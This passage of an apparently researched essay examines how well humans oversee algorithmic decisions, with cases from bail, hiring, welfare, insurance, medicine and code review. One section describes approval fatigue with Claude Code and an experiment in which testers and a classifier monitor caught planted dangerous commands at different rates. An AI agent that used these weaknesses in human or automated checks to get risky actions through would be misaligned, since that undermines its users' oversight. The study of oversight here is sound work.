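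*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from corrected inputs. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked wrongly. They therefore overruled 43 per cent of the wrong marks and, since the overall rate was 34 per cent, fewer than 34 per cent of the right ones.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. The investigations support their judgement, since social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases that had been scored too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other cases in that band. Scores that were too high had a clear effect on what staff did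 only in the top band.

"Wrong" here means different from the recalculated score, which can also be wrong about a child. The fault was easier to catch than most errors, because the staff had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, even when the model had received a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score, and the paper leaves open whether people hired later would do as well. The software showed only the score, and the paper notes that a neat summary of the model's inputs might have discouraged staff from checking the original records.

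### Recruiters who looked beyond the AI's list

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, can also look beyond the software's recommendations by searching a database of over 180,000 CVs. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by these recruiters. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 candidates, and the recruiter could either review the list before searching the database or skip it. On average, recruiters contacted 23 people per vacancy.

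Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers measured gender balance with a ratio that equals 1 when women in the database are as likely as men to hear from a recruiter. If the company had contacted the AI's top choices, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the AI's list and 0.85 when they went through it first. When they went through it first, the ratio was 0.79 for the people they contacted from the list and 0.88 for those they found afterwards. So recruiters improved the balance when they chose from the list, and more so when they searched elsewhere. The software hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which would have made it hard for recruiters to count women.

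The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 is weak evidence that the AI's list helped, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use it for, partly by industry and difficulty, and the two groups of vacancies may already have differed. A firmer comparison looks only at the vacancies where recruiters used the list. The AI's top choices alone would have produced a ratio of 0.71 there, while the recruiters achieved 0.85.

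But the ratio counts everyone in the database, qualified or not. If many of the vacancies were for electricians, even a fair recruiter would contact more men than women. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the study can't show whether the more balanced lists contained better candidates.

### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses data on how hires turned out at 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the rating but let them hire whom they liked. The study counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they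 could have made.

The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. This mattered to the employers because they paid for weeks of training, and half of the workers who had left did so within 99 days. Managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner, with an increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate going with 6 to 7 per cent shorter stays. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have had hires who stayed longer.

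The firms normally could not know how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. But a month or more later they hired some of the applicants they had passed over, which gave the researchers a partial answer. Green applicants whom a manager had first passed over for a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red one, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 12 per cent longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed only 4 per cent longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

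Managers might have been choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no sign of this. A more serious weakness is that their data didn't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down looks the same as one who ignored them. The result held when the researchers used only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely to have happened.

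These are averages, and some of the exceptions were surely right. The study suggests that the firms would have gained by allowing fewer, especially from the managers who made the most exceptions. But a high override rate may not reliably identify a bank's worst officers, because the bail records show that good and bad overseers can have similar rates.

### Judges who overruled bail recommendations

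The study by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city on the US east coast between 2016 and 2020. Judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. They receive a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overruled 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

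The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as that judge did. A lenient judge therefore doesn't look worse just because she releases more people. In signal detection terms, this removes the effect of the judge's threshold, so the comparison measures her ability to tell risky defendants from safe ones.

On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random.

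The better and worse judges overruled at similar rates, so a court couldn't have identified its best judges by monitoring override rates. Both groups also overruled for defendants who looked similar on paper. The judges themselves had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, though the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the algorithm ignored. The report might mention that a defendant was homeless, or that a court officer had seen signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug or alcohol problems and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to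 aggravating factors noted in the report. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

Angelova and colleagues present these explanations as suggestive. But the judges usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the better judges had little chance to gather more information. Most of the facts they used were probably on a page that every judge received. The worse judges had the authority to overrule and access to the facts, but lacked the competence to tell which facts mattered.

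Letting only the best tenth of judges overrule the algorithm would be hard, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them reliably, even with more than three years of data. The researchers suggest teaching judges which of the facts missing from the algorithm are worth considering. This seems sensible, but they didn't test it.

Public pressure changed how often judges overruled algorithmic recommendations. In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of missed court dates and new arrests changed little.

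### Spanish police and the domestic-violence score

Spain's interior ministry runs VioGén, a system that estimates how likely a woman who has reported a violent partner is to suffer further violence. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into a risk level from negligible to extreme. The level guides how much protection she gets. An officer who thinks it is too low can raise it. In a 2022 audit, the Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, reported that officers kept the software's level in 95 per cent of cases.

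This means that officers corrected at most 5 per cent of the levels, so if more than that were wrong, some errors stood. The software's level is nearly always the final one, even though the officer makes the final decision. But the officers answer the questionnaire themselves, so their view of the case already affects the score. An officer who accepts the result may be partly agreeing with her own judgment, so the low rate of changes doesn't prove automation bias.

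The audit figure also doesn't show how many risk levels were wrong. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, of 98 women whose killings were examined in a judicial review, VioGén had rated 55 at negligible or low risk. That is alarming, but a review of killings can't provide an error rate, because it leaves out women with low ratings who came to no further harm. High ratings are hard to check too, because if the police protect a woman and her partner stays away, the protection may have worked, or he may never have intended to come back.

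The ministry could learn more by having a second officer assess a random sample of cases without seeing the level the software assigned. Poland could have learned more in the same way about its former system for profiling the unemployed, in which job-centre clerks changed fewer than one in 100 of the assigned categories.

### Colonoscopy after doctors get used to AI

People who nearly always accept a system's answer also get less practice at finding their own. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues, examined whether doctors lost skill in this way at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. From then on, the examination date determined whether the doctor used it.

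The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

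Critics questioned whether AI caused the drop. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose their skills within three months. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same period, so other changes could also explain the result.

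The figures for examinations with AI support these doubts. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also lower than the 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. The patients or the working conditions had probably changed, unless the AI made the doctors worse even while they were using it. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors in the study missed.

Still, the result is worrying enough to test again, preferably over years and with a comparison group. A doctor who waits for the AI's marks may search the rest of the screen less carefully, and could carry that habit into examinations without the AI. The habit might form within weeks, well before she lost any manual skill. It would also make her less useful as an overseer, since she is supposed to find the growths that the AI fails to mark.

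### Code review when the volume triples

Overseers who keep their skills can still run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Developers there submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague can read and comment on before it joins the product. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 per cent of these changes.

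The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI reviewed grew from about 19 to 84 per cent.

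The total number of changes had tripled, and the share that no human reviewed had risen from 11 to 32 per cent. People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, while the number that no human reviewed had grown roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

When a reviewer approves code without comment, she may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or she may not have read it carefully at all. A loan officer's click on "confirm" is ambiguous in the same way. He et al. found no sudden drop in code quality, since the share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly. But this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

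Reviewers don't seem to have been more careless with AI-written code than with other code. After the company set its target, AI-written changes got about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. So the problem seems to be the volume of work more than a special trust in AI. But these figures come from one company, which had generous AI budgets and had chosen to send more of the reviewing to software.

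### Approving what an AI agent does

Developers who use AI agents also have to approve actions while the agent works. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

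According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That could be reasonable, since most commands are safe. The figure covers only the requests that users still see. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed.

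To estimate how often people reject dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A separate AI classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

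Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with the classifier, so they need independent confirmation. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report the false-override rate of the testers or the classifier in this experiment.

The results also show that a tired human might add little as a second check. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught 6 of these, or about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of those the classifier blocked. So the testers were more likely to miss a dangerous command if the classifier had missed it too.

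Users reject an agent's proposals far more often when it presents a plan before it starts: they reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of requests to carry out single actions. A plan comes up less often and is easier to compare with what the user wants. But these are again only override rates, which don't measure whether users decided correctly. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, or approve one that contains a serious mistake.

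With experience, users seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on Anthropic's usage data, says that new users let every action through automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a second-hand summary of the same research, reports that this share rises to more than 40 per cent among experienced users, while the interruption rate rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users may have learned when the agent is likely to go wrong, or they may interrupt more because they no longer approve each action first. The data don't show how many of the interruptions prevented a mistake.

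## Inquiries and interviews: why people with authority did not use it

Usage data can show that a person approved an output, but inquiries and interviews better explain why. Wagner et al. (2025) suggest asking which options a human reviewer has, what data she sees, whether she has enough time, and what accountability and liability come with the role. These questions help compare four cases in which someone had, or was supposed to have, the power to stop wrong outputs and seldom used it. In three of the cases, the software followed fairly simple rules and was not AI in the modern sense, but the people checking it had much the same problem as a loan officer looking at a score.

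### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how it worked in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The software scored the answers to 24 questions. It took eight, such as age and education, from existing records, and an adviser entered the other 16 after an interview. About a third of job seekers ended up in the third profile, which shut them out of the job centres' regular programmes. They had no right of appeal, so they depended on the adviser's power to change the profile.

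Advisers knew they had this power, since 49.3 per cent of them used it at least once, but they changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. At that rate, an adviser with the average caseload of 234 unemployed people would change one or two profiles if each person were profiled once.

An adviser who accepted a profile could move on to the next person, but one who changed it had to type a justification and saw an on-screen reminder that the system recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these changes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, so advisers in those offices had formal authority to change a profile but little or no freedom to use it.

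Advisers also had little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the adviser had to ask. In 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. The EDPS reports that advisers lacked training and clear guidelines, and that the software presented its results in a way that made the results hard to judge. The ministry's training material did tell advisers they could change a profile if a job seeker's attitude seemed not to match his answers, but that is advice for catching people who game the questionnaire rather than for catching wrong profiles.

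Like the Spanish police who use VioGén, the advisers could also affect the result through the answers they entered. The figure of 0.58 per cent does not include this. For example, the software's list of 22 obstacles to finding work left out homelessness. Some advisers ticked the nearest option, such as "too much competition", and others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a later article based on interviews, documents and statistics, found that advisers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and worked around it instead.

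A workaround spares the adviser from justifying herself, but it also hides what she did. The ministry couldn't learn which profiles were wrong, and the job seeker, who never saw the answers on the screen, couldn't object. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) traces the advisers' behaviour to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Automation bias alone would poorly explain why people who distrusted the software found ways to get round it.

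### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had declared with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, the software could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned $13,000 in the first half of the year and was unemployed in the second. The software would treat him as having earned $500 every fortnight, including those when he was on benefits, and could calculate a debt he didn't owe.

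Accounts differ on what staff could review. The EDPS says that staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but that many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, describes less human involvement in the online version that began in 2016. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer examined a discrepancy and could ask the employer for payslips. In the online version, recipients had to explain the discrepancy, and if they didn't, the software generally averaged their income and raised a debt without an officer looking at the file. The Commission considered this removal of people a key factor in the harm.

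For most of the online debts, no one reviewed the software's result before the notice went out, so these were not cases of a reviewer failing to use her power. The EDPS's description seems to fit the stages in which officers handled the files themselves. Even then, the tax record gave an officer only a yearly total, whereas benefits depended on fortnightly earnings. Staff could also step in when a recipient contacted them, but the early letters omitted the compliance helpline's number. In late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 initial letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year, so its staff could not have checked each case as they used to.

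Some people pointed out the flaw. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Commission that she had written to the head of her department in 2017 about errors in the scheme. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. He had the competence to overrule the software, but his authority covered only the debts in the cases he heard. An appeal might have led to a ruling that applied more widely, but the department did not appeal. It went on raising debts in the same way until 2019, and later had to repay more than 700 million dollars.

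An officer who stopped a debt would have been working against savings of more than a billion dollars that the government had already budgeted for. The consequences for her personally are harder to establish. The targets that the EDPS mentions suggest that stopping a debt would have counted against her, but Taylor's evidence suggests that managers could also ignore an objection.

### Insurance claims refused in batches

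The American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to check whether the tests and treatments on a claim were ones that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. If they weren't, one of the company's doctors signed the refusal. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that a doctor could refuse 50 claims in ten seconds.

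These doctors had the authority to accept or refuse a claim and the medical training to judge it, but they signed without opening the patient's file, so they couldn't use that training. Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, used for low-cost procedures, and that nobody went without care because the patients had already had the treatment. But a patient could still receive a bill that a doctor might have spared her after reading the file. In an internal document that the reporters found, Cigna estimated that only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal a refusal for one type of test.

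The evidence that being thorough could put a reviewer's job at risk comes mainly from one person, Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who did a different kind of review. She told ProPublica in 2024 that she went back to patients' records because the nurses' summaries sometimes contained mistakes. She said that the company ranked its doctors by output and threatened to dismiss her for being too slow. Cigna replied that it expects its doctors to carry out thorough and independent reviews.

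Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let others go ahead, including the claim that Cigna had broken the terms of its own plans, which said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. At that stage a judge assumes the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish how the doctors worked.

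A similar lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, concerns a tool that predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, and that staff who didn't risked discipline. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the patients' contract claims proceed. If STAT's account is right, staff had almost no room to use their judgement, because they risked discipline even when they had good reason to depart from the prediction.

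### Two court orders drafted with AI

In the summer of 2025 two American federal judges issued and then withdrew orders that contained errors produced with AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the judges for an explanation and published their replies in October. Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his rules and without telling anyone. Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary order against a state law. That order named people who were not parties to the case.

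The judges had full authority over these drafts. No manager counted their corrections, and they or their staff could have looked up a cited case in minutes. Both judges said that the drafts had gone out by mistake, before the usual checks. Neals also didn't know that his draft contained AI output. Most legal duties of oversight, including the AI Act's duty about automation bias, assume that the overseer knows AI was used.

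Both judges changed their procedures. Neals had banned AI only orally, so he put the ban in writing. Wingate added a second, independent review and had staff attach printed copies of the cases cited in a draft. The judges' letters are the main evidence of what went wrong, and both judges had an incentive to attribute the errors to junior staff. Wingate had at first described the errors as clerical, and the use of AI came out only when the senator asked.

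### The causes the cases share

The table shows which cases support each cause. A dash means that the case offers little or no evidence for it.

| Cause | Poland | Robodebt | Insurance | Court orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume or savings targets, or too little time | 234 job seekers per adviser, interviews of about five minutes | Savings already in the budget; staff targets, according to the EDPS | Doctors ranked by output, according to Day | – |
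| Having to justify only departures from the output | Written justification for each change | – | UnitedHealth's 1 per cent target, according to STAT | – |
| Fear of blame | Ministry inspection, supervisors' reactions | – | Threat of dismissal, according to Day | – |
| Missing information | Results hard to judge | No fortnightly earnings | Patient files left unopened | A judge unaware of the AI |
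| Unclear role | No clear guidelines | Disputed whether staff were reviewers at all | – | A ban on AI given only orally |

Missing information appears in every column, but for different reasons. The Australian tax record did not contain the fortnightly earnings, so an officer had to get them elsewhere. Cigna's doctors could have opened the file, but the pace of work, at a second per claim, kept them from doing so. Better software would have helped in Australia but done little for Cigna's doctors.

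The clearest evidence that staff had to justify a decision only when they departed from the system's output comes from Poland, where the software itself imposed this rule. The rule makes accepting an output quicker and safer than changing it, even for an adviser whom nobody threatens. She probably needs stronger reasons to overrule an output as a result. Fear of blame also discourages overruling, so protection from reprisals, as in the EU's platform work directive, could matter.

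An unclear role is harder to isolate as a cause. The EDPS observes that organisations often introduce a system without telling staff whether they are expected, or even permitted, to challenge it. It mentions judges and police officers in the Basque Country who reportedly had too little training to know what to do with a risk score for partner violence. In the workshops where people checked an AI's grading, participants told Faas and colleagues that they needed to understand their role and responsibilities clearly. But an overseer can know her role and still put her employer first, as the bankers interviewed for the Joint Research Centre did.

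Inquiries mostly follow failures, so these cases can't show how often the same causes defeat oversight. Many offices have targets, and some of those offices may check AI outputs well, so finding targets in three failures doesn't prove that the targets caused them. The Polish case is slightly better evidence about causes, because offices used the same software differently. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer's result was final, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment. Local management and working habits seem to explain the difference, but they weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the offices could also have played a part.

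Witnesses also defend themselves, so the strongest evidence here is material that existed before the inquiries and interviews began, such as the ministry's statistics on changed profiles and Cigna's records of how long its doctors spent on claims.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in Elish's cases the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

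One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They reacted wrongly and the plane stalled, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots got much of the blame. Elish argues, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that people do badly when they have to take over at the last minute in an emergency. Bainbridge had made much the same point about process plants, but Elish adds that the person who was nearest to the controls looks like the cause afterwards.

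The death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 is a harder case. The car was driving itself, and the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised her for being distracted and Uber for not doing enough to make sure its drivers kept watching the road. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She deserved some of the blame, since watching the road was her job. The idea of the crumple zone is useful here for comparing how much of the blame she took with how much of the control she had.

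The four cases support Elish's idea less than one might expect. The Royal Commission directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials, and the patients sued the insurers. The Polish advisers feared blame for departing from the software's result, but there is no sign that they took the blame for its mistakes. These two kinds of blame have opposite effects. A loan officer who expects blame for the wrong refusals she lets through has a reason to overrule more often, while one who expects blame for her exceptions has a reason to overrule less.

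Green worries that requiring human oversight can let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do, because they can blame the person who was supposed to catch it. An agency that avoids accountability this way also has less reason to fix the algorithm.

### Feeling responsible for a drone

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. Their 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone in trouble, for example in bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on their group, they could select all six actions, or only four, two or one because a simulated AI had greyed out the others as unsafe. In the last video, every action led to a crash so that all participants experienced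 a failure.

People who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than those in the other three groups. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. The group with one action chose faster and saved the drone more often, which is unsurprising because the AI had left them only the right answer. Participants rated the developer's responsibility about the same in every group. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. Its summary reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

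Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Doing so could not save the drone, so it was what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A loan officer whose only working button is "confirm" is in a similar position, and the experiment suggests she would feel less responsible for wrongly refusing a loan. She might then check less carefully, though the experiment didn't test this.

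People also seem to need very little choice to feel responsible. Having two actions to choose from made participants feel as responsible as having six, and Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add a useless second option to produce this feeling. An officer could then feel responsible for outcomes she had no real chance of changing. However, the participants were novices with nothing at stake. They also judged their own responsibility, so the experiment can't show whom a court or the public would blame.

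### Liability and actual control

Courts will have to decide who pays when an overseer lets a harmful output through. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents a proposal by the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, who compares Spain and France. She argues that a court should determine fault by asking whether the person had a material capacity to control the process and actually used it, not by treating a signature on the decision as conclusive.

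Her test for control has four conditions: access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. The first two roughly cover what an overseer must know, and the other two what the overseer must be able to do. As in Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility, it would be hard to blame a loan officer whose software hid the payslips.

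Poor oversight would not be enough for liability, because the applicant would also have to show that it caused his loss. He can rarely prove that a careful officer would have noticed the sick pay. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could, where appropriate, use the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for a lost probability. Suppose a careful officer would have caught the error 60 per cent of the time, and the wrong refusal made the applicant take a loan elsewhere that cost him 1,000 euros more. He could then receive 600 euros.

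If the officer had no control, the court would have to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered before holding the bank or the provider liable. If the provider's software could display payslips and the bank switched this off to save time, the bank controlled what the officer saw. If the provider never built such a display, it may be more at fault, although the bank chose to buy the product. Silva Urdaneta treats Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act as relevant to how much care a court may expect, but not as rules that make anyone who breaks them automatically liable.

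This would be fairer to overseers than holding them responsible just because they signed, and it would give employers a reason to care about what their staff can see and do. It would also make cases harder to prove, because the applicant doesn't know what was on the officer's screen and the bank holds any records there are. Silva Urdaneta treats such records as evidence of control, not as part of it, and she expects that Spanish and French rules on evidence and employers' liability could lead to quite different results for the same refusal.

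## Proposals for organising oversight, and how far they have been tested

A court can make a bank pay for poor oversight only after someone has been harmed. Several proposals aim to prevent that harm by changing who approves a system, who checks the overseer or how many files the overseer has to read. Researchers have tested some parts of these proposals, but nobody seems to have tested any of them as a whole.

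### Green's case against relying on a reviewer

Green argues that laws requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. Public worry about a faulty algorithm ought to push an agency to repair or drop it. If the agency can promise that a person will check the outputs, people worry less and the agency leaves the algorithm unchanged.

Green finds this pattern in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on COMPAS. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to show to judges. He makes a similar complaint about Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected.

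The reviewer is also easy to blame when a system fails. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief later blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

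Green would object to some systems even if reviewers caught every error. He thinks effective oversight of police facial recognition would make an unjust practice harder to oppose. This is a moral claim about surveillance, which evidence about hit rates can't settle. But a better reviewer clearly helps with a credit scoring model, whose main fault is that it is sometimes wrong.

### Evidence and approval before use

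Green's remedy is what he calls institutional oversight. An agency first writes a report that justifies using an algorithm and gives evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or an elected body must then approve the report before the agency may use the algorithm.

To justify the algorithm, the agency must consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If fixed rules settle the decision and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, Green would let it decide with little human involvement. If the decision needs judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm may help only if tests show it improves their decisions. Green would also ban some uses outright.

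The agency would test oversight in experiments, first with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and then with the staff who will do the work. After adopting the algorithm, it would keep monitoring how staff use it, for example by checking for racial disparities in when they overrule it. As an example of public approval, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it in public before voting.

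This rule is aimed at a cause of failure that training cannot fix: leaders adopt a system their staff can't check and leave the staff to answer for it. It would have required the Australian government to defend income averaging in public before Robodebt began. That might have stopped the scheme, but a government counting on the savings could also have written a reassuring report.

Green cites precedents for his remedy but reports no trial of it. None of the oversight policies he surveyed required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before using the algorithm. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, published while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised trials of oversight as part of the checks that high-risk systems must pass. The Act as adopted doesn't require these trials.

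Such trials would be feasible but fairly large. Suppose a bank wants to compare two screen designs, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong outputs with one and 40 per cent with the other. The bank would need about 100 wrong outputs in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, each group would have to review about 5,000 files, so the bank would probably have to plant errors.

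### Why someone should still read the file

Green does not want agencies to let algorithms run without human reviewers. Approval happens before use and concerns the system as a whole, so a public body could rightly approve an excellent credit model that still treats the van buyer's sick pay as his normal wage. Other faults appear only after approval. When Allegheny County's software began to read some inputs as zero, the screeners who had heard the calls were in a position to notice.

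Green himself also sets out a moral case for individual review. Judges, social workers and other officials apply general rules to people whose circumstances the rule-makers did not foresee. An algorithm follows rules fixed in advance, so it can't adapt to a case that is new to it. Many people also believe that a decision about them should take their own situation into account. But discretion lets in bias and inconsistency. The worse bail judges, for example, gave too much weight to an out-of-state address.

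The two arrangements can work together because they catch different errors. Testing before use can reveal that a model is bad at assessing couriers, while a reviewer can discover that one courier's payslip is misleading.

### Institutionalised distrust

The EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux, one of the two scholars who distinguished approval from correction. Laux borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka the idea that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. They assume that officials may fail or serve themselves, and they limit officials' power accordingly. Laux applies the same assumption to the people who oversee AI, and derives six principles:

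- Justification: the organisation reports why it needs the system and what it expects the system to achieve.
- Periodic mandates: auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the provider or the organisation.
- Collective decisions: several people or bodies take part, which dilutes individual bias but doesn't guarantee that they know more.
- Limited institutional competence: each body has a narrow remit, so that none can take over all the decisions. ("Competence" here means legal remit, not skill.)
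- Justiciability and accountability: people can challenge public and private institutions in court.
- Transparency: the organisation discloses how the oversight works, whether it is genuine or symbolic, whether it relies on AI itself, and how well it performed in tests.

These principles address overseers whose aims don't fit the role, such as the bankers who said they would put the bank's interest before fairness. A review panel with members from outside the bank would have less reason to favour the bank. But a loan officer who rotates out after a year takes her knowledge of the model's mistakes with her, so fixed terms suit auditors better than front-line overseers.

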